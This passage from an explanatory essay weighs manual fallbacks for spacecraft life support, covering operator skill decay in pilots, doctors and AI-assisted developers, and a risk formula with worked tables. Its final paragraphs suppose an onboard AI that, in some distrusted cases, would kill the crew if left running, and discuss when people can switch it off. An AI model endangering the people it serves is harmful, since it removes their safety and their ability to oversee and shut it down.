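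Designers also have to choose how small a part the crew should be able to replace. Swapping a whole box is quick and needs little training, but each spare is heavy. Replacing a single valve inside the box saves mass but requires more tools, more skill and a way to test the repair. NASA advises designers to use the same parts across vehicles and systems, which reduces spares and training. But if a system and its backup use the same valve, a bad batch could disable both, so designers do better to standardize parts within each system but not between a system and its backup.

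### Skills that fade

A fallback that depends on people can deteriorate even when all its hardware works, because operators can lose their skills. Skill decay has long been a problem for armed forces, whose members train for tasks they may never perform for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of the research, notes that it is also especially common in automated systems, because operators may rarely or never need their manual skills.

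In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators lose their skill through lack of practice, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors may never acquire.

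In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills airline pilots keep. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator for about five hours. Each pilot flew with different amounts of automation. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

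The pilots could still fly by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. Yet without either, they went off course in one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They missed their assigned speed in seven of 48, compared with four of 48 on full automation, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial automation sometimes gave worse results than none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed their speed 38% of the time with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but 6% of the time without the flight director.

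They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight and dealing with faulty instruments.

| Task without the usual automatic help | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
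| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 |

Casner and colleagues found that only one pilot completed a navigation exercise without any of the errors they were looking for. When they switched off the system that normally announces instrument failures, the pilots still nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but about a third didn't check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

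Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors and took longer to recover from the false airspeed readings. That fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation is doing, though some pilots may just be less attentive in general.

The study was small, and it did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. It therefore shows which skills were weak, but not how much they had faded. Some of the evidence that skills fade comes from a 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

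This suggests that a life-support crew will probably remember how to fit a canister or turn a valve long after they have become slow at diagnosing which machine has failed. A fallback that needs little diagnosis, such as lithium hydroxide, should therefore stay usable longer without practice.

Recent studies suggest that people who work with AI can also lose skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in "Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy", studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. If it does,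 these doctors' skill weakened within months, even though they had practised it thousands of times.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in "How AI Impacts Skill Formation", ran a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This was a single short session, but it supports Bainbridge's worry that the next generation of operators may never learn to diagnose faults. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

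### Does the fallback lower the risk?

A fallback can also kill people, as the oxygen candle on HMS Tireless did. It lowers the risk of a fatal accident only if

n × w > a

where n is the chance that the crew will need the fallback during a mission, w the chance that it then works, and a the chance that it causes a fatal accident itself.

Suppose a crew needs the fallback on one mission in 200, the fallback works 60% of the time, and it causes a fatal accident on one mission in 1,000. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrative.

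| Case | Needed | Works | Fatal accidents prevented per 100,000 missions | Fatal accidents caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised crew | 1 in 200 | 0.6 | 300 | 100 |
| Crew out of practice | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| Better automation | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Better automation, crew out of practice | 1 in 2,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 |

With a practised crew, the fallback prevents three times as many fatal accidents as it causes. It causes more than it prevents if lack of practice reduces its chance of working to 0.1, or if the crew stays as skilled but better automation makes the fallback needed only a tenth as often. If Bainbridge is right, these two changes will tend to occur together, because a crew that seldom has to step in gets little practice.

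Drills can restore the skill, but they may add danger. In the example, raising w from 0.1 to 0.6 prevents 250 fatal accidents per 100,000 missions. With 30 monthly drills on each mission, drilling is worthwhile only if each drill has less than a 1-in-12,000 chance of killing someone. Burning a real oxygen candle each time might not meet that standard. At Mir's rate of about one fire per 2,500 candles, burning 30 candles would give a 1.2% chance of a fire. The drills would then do more harm than good if more than about one in five fires were fatal.

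Crews can avoid most of this risk by practising with dummy canisters and simulated faults, and designers can reduce it too. Lithium hydroxide dust is caustic, but the canisters cannot burst into flames as oxygen candles can, so the danger of the candles is not a good reason to give up the canisters as well.

### What the test leaves out

The test counts fatal accidents but ignores how many people each one kills. The explosion on Tireless killed two men, but losing the air supply could kill everyone aboard. If a fallback accident would kill two people and a life-support failure would kill 100, even the out-of-practice crew in the first example should keep the fallback. Per 100,000 missions, it would save 5,000 lives and cause 200 deaths. On a small spacecraft, where a fire could kill the whole crew, counting accidents is about right.

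It also doesn't account for other uses of the same mass or time. A fallback may reduce the risk and still be a worse choice than a second machine. For repairable faults, 210 kg of canisters is worth carrying, but it won't get a crew home from Mars if the scrubber fails permanently in the first month.

These numbers may be badly wrong. To be 95% confident that automation fails on no more than one mission in 2,000, engineers would need about 6,000 missions in a row without a failure. No crewed spacecraft will fly close to that many, so engineers have to estimate the rate from tests of parts. According to Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues, by June 2016 only 16% of the critical components in the station's American segment had run longer than their predicted average time between failures. They estimate that 95% confidence requires a running time of about three times that average.

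Uncertainty about how often a fallback will be needed usually favours keeping it. Suppose designers believe that new automation has cut the need from one mission in 200 to one in 2,000, but suspect that it may be no better than before. If the fallback still works 60% of the time, they should keep it if they think the chance that their suspicion is right is more than about 26%. Even a fairly small chance of the higher rate can justify the fallback, because it would then be needed ten times as often. But a, the risk that the fallback itself adds, is uncertain too, as the Ministry of Defence found with the candle on Tireless.

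The fault that makes the fallback necessary may also disable it. A power cut that stops the scrubber may also stop the fan that pushes air through the canisters, and a fire may block the way to them. So w should be the chance that the fallback works in the conditions that make it necessary. A drill in a well-lit, well-ventilated cabin will overestimate that chance. If the fallback works 60% of the time when intact, but the original fault disables it in half of all cases, w is 0.3. In the first example, the fallback would still pass with this value, but by a much smaller margin.

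People may also want to switch off automation that is still running because they no longer trust it. The example leaves out this use of the fallback, which may matter more for an AI than for a simple controller. Suppose that on one mission in 50 the crew has reason to distrust the AI, and that in a tenth of those cases it would have killed them if left on. That adds one mission in 500 on which they need the fallback. Even if the automation breaks down only once in 2,000 missions, the fallback would then prevent 150 fatal accidents per 100,000 missions and cause 100.

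That benefit depends on people being willing to use the fallback when they only suspect a problem, and they have reason to wait if the fallback is poor. If they cannot switch the AI back on in time, they should turn it off only when they think it is more likely to kill them than the fallback is to fail. In the first example, the practised crew would have to put the chance that the AI will kill them above 40%, and the crew out of practice would have to put it above 90%.
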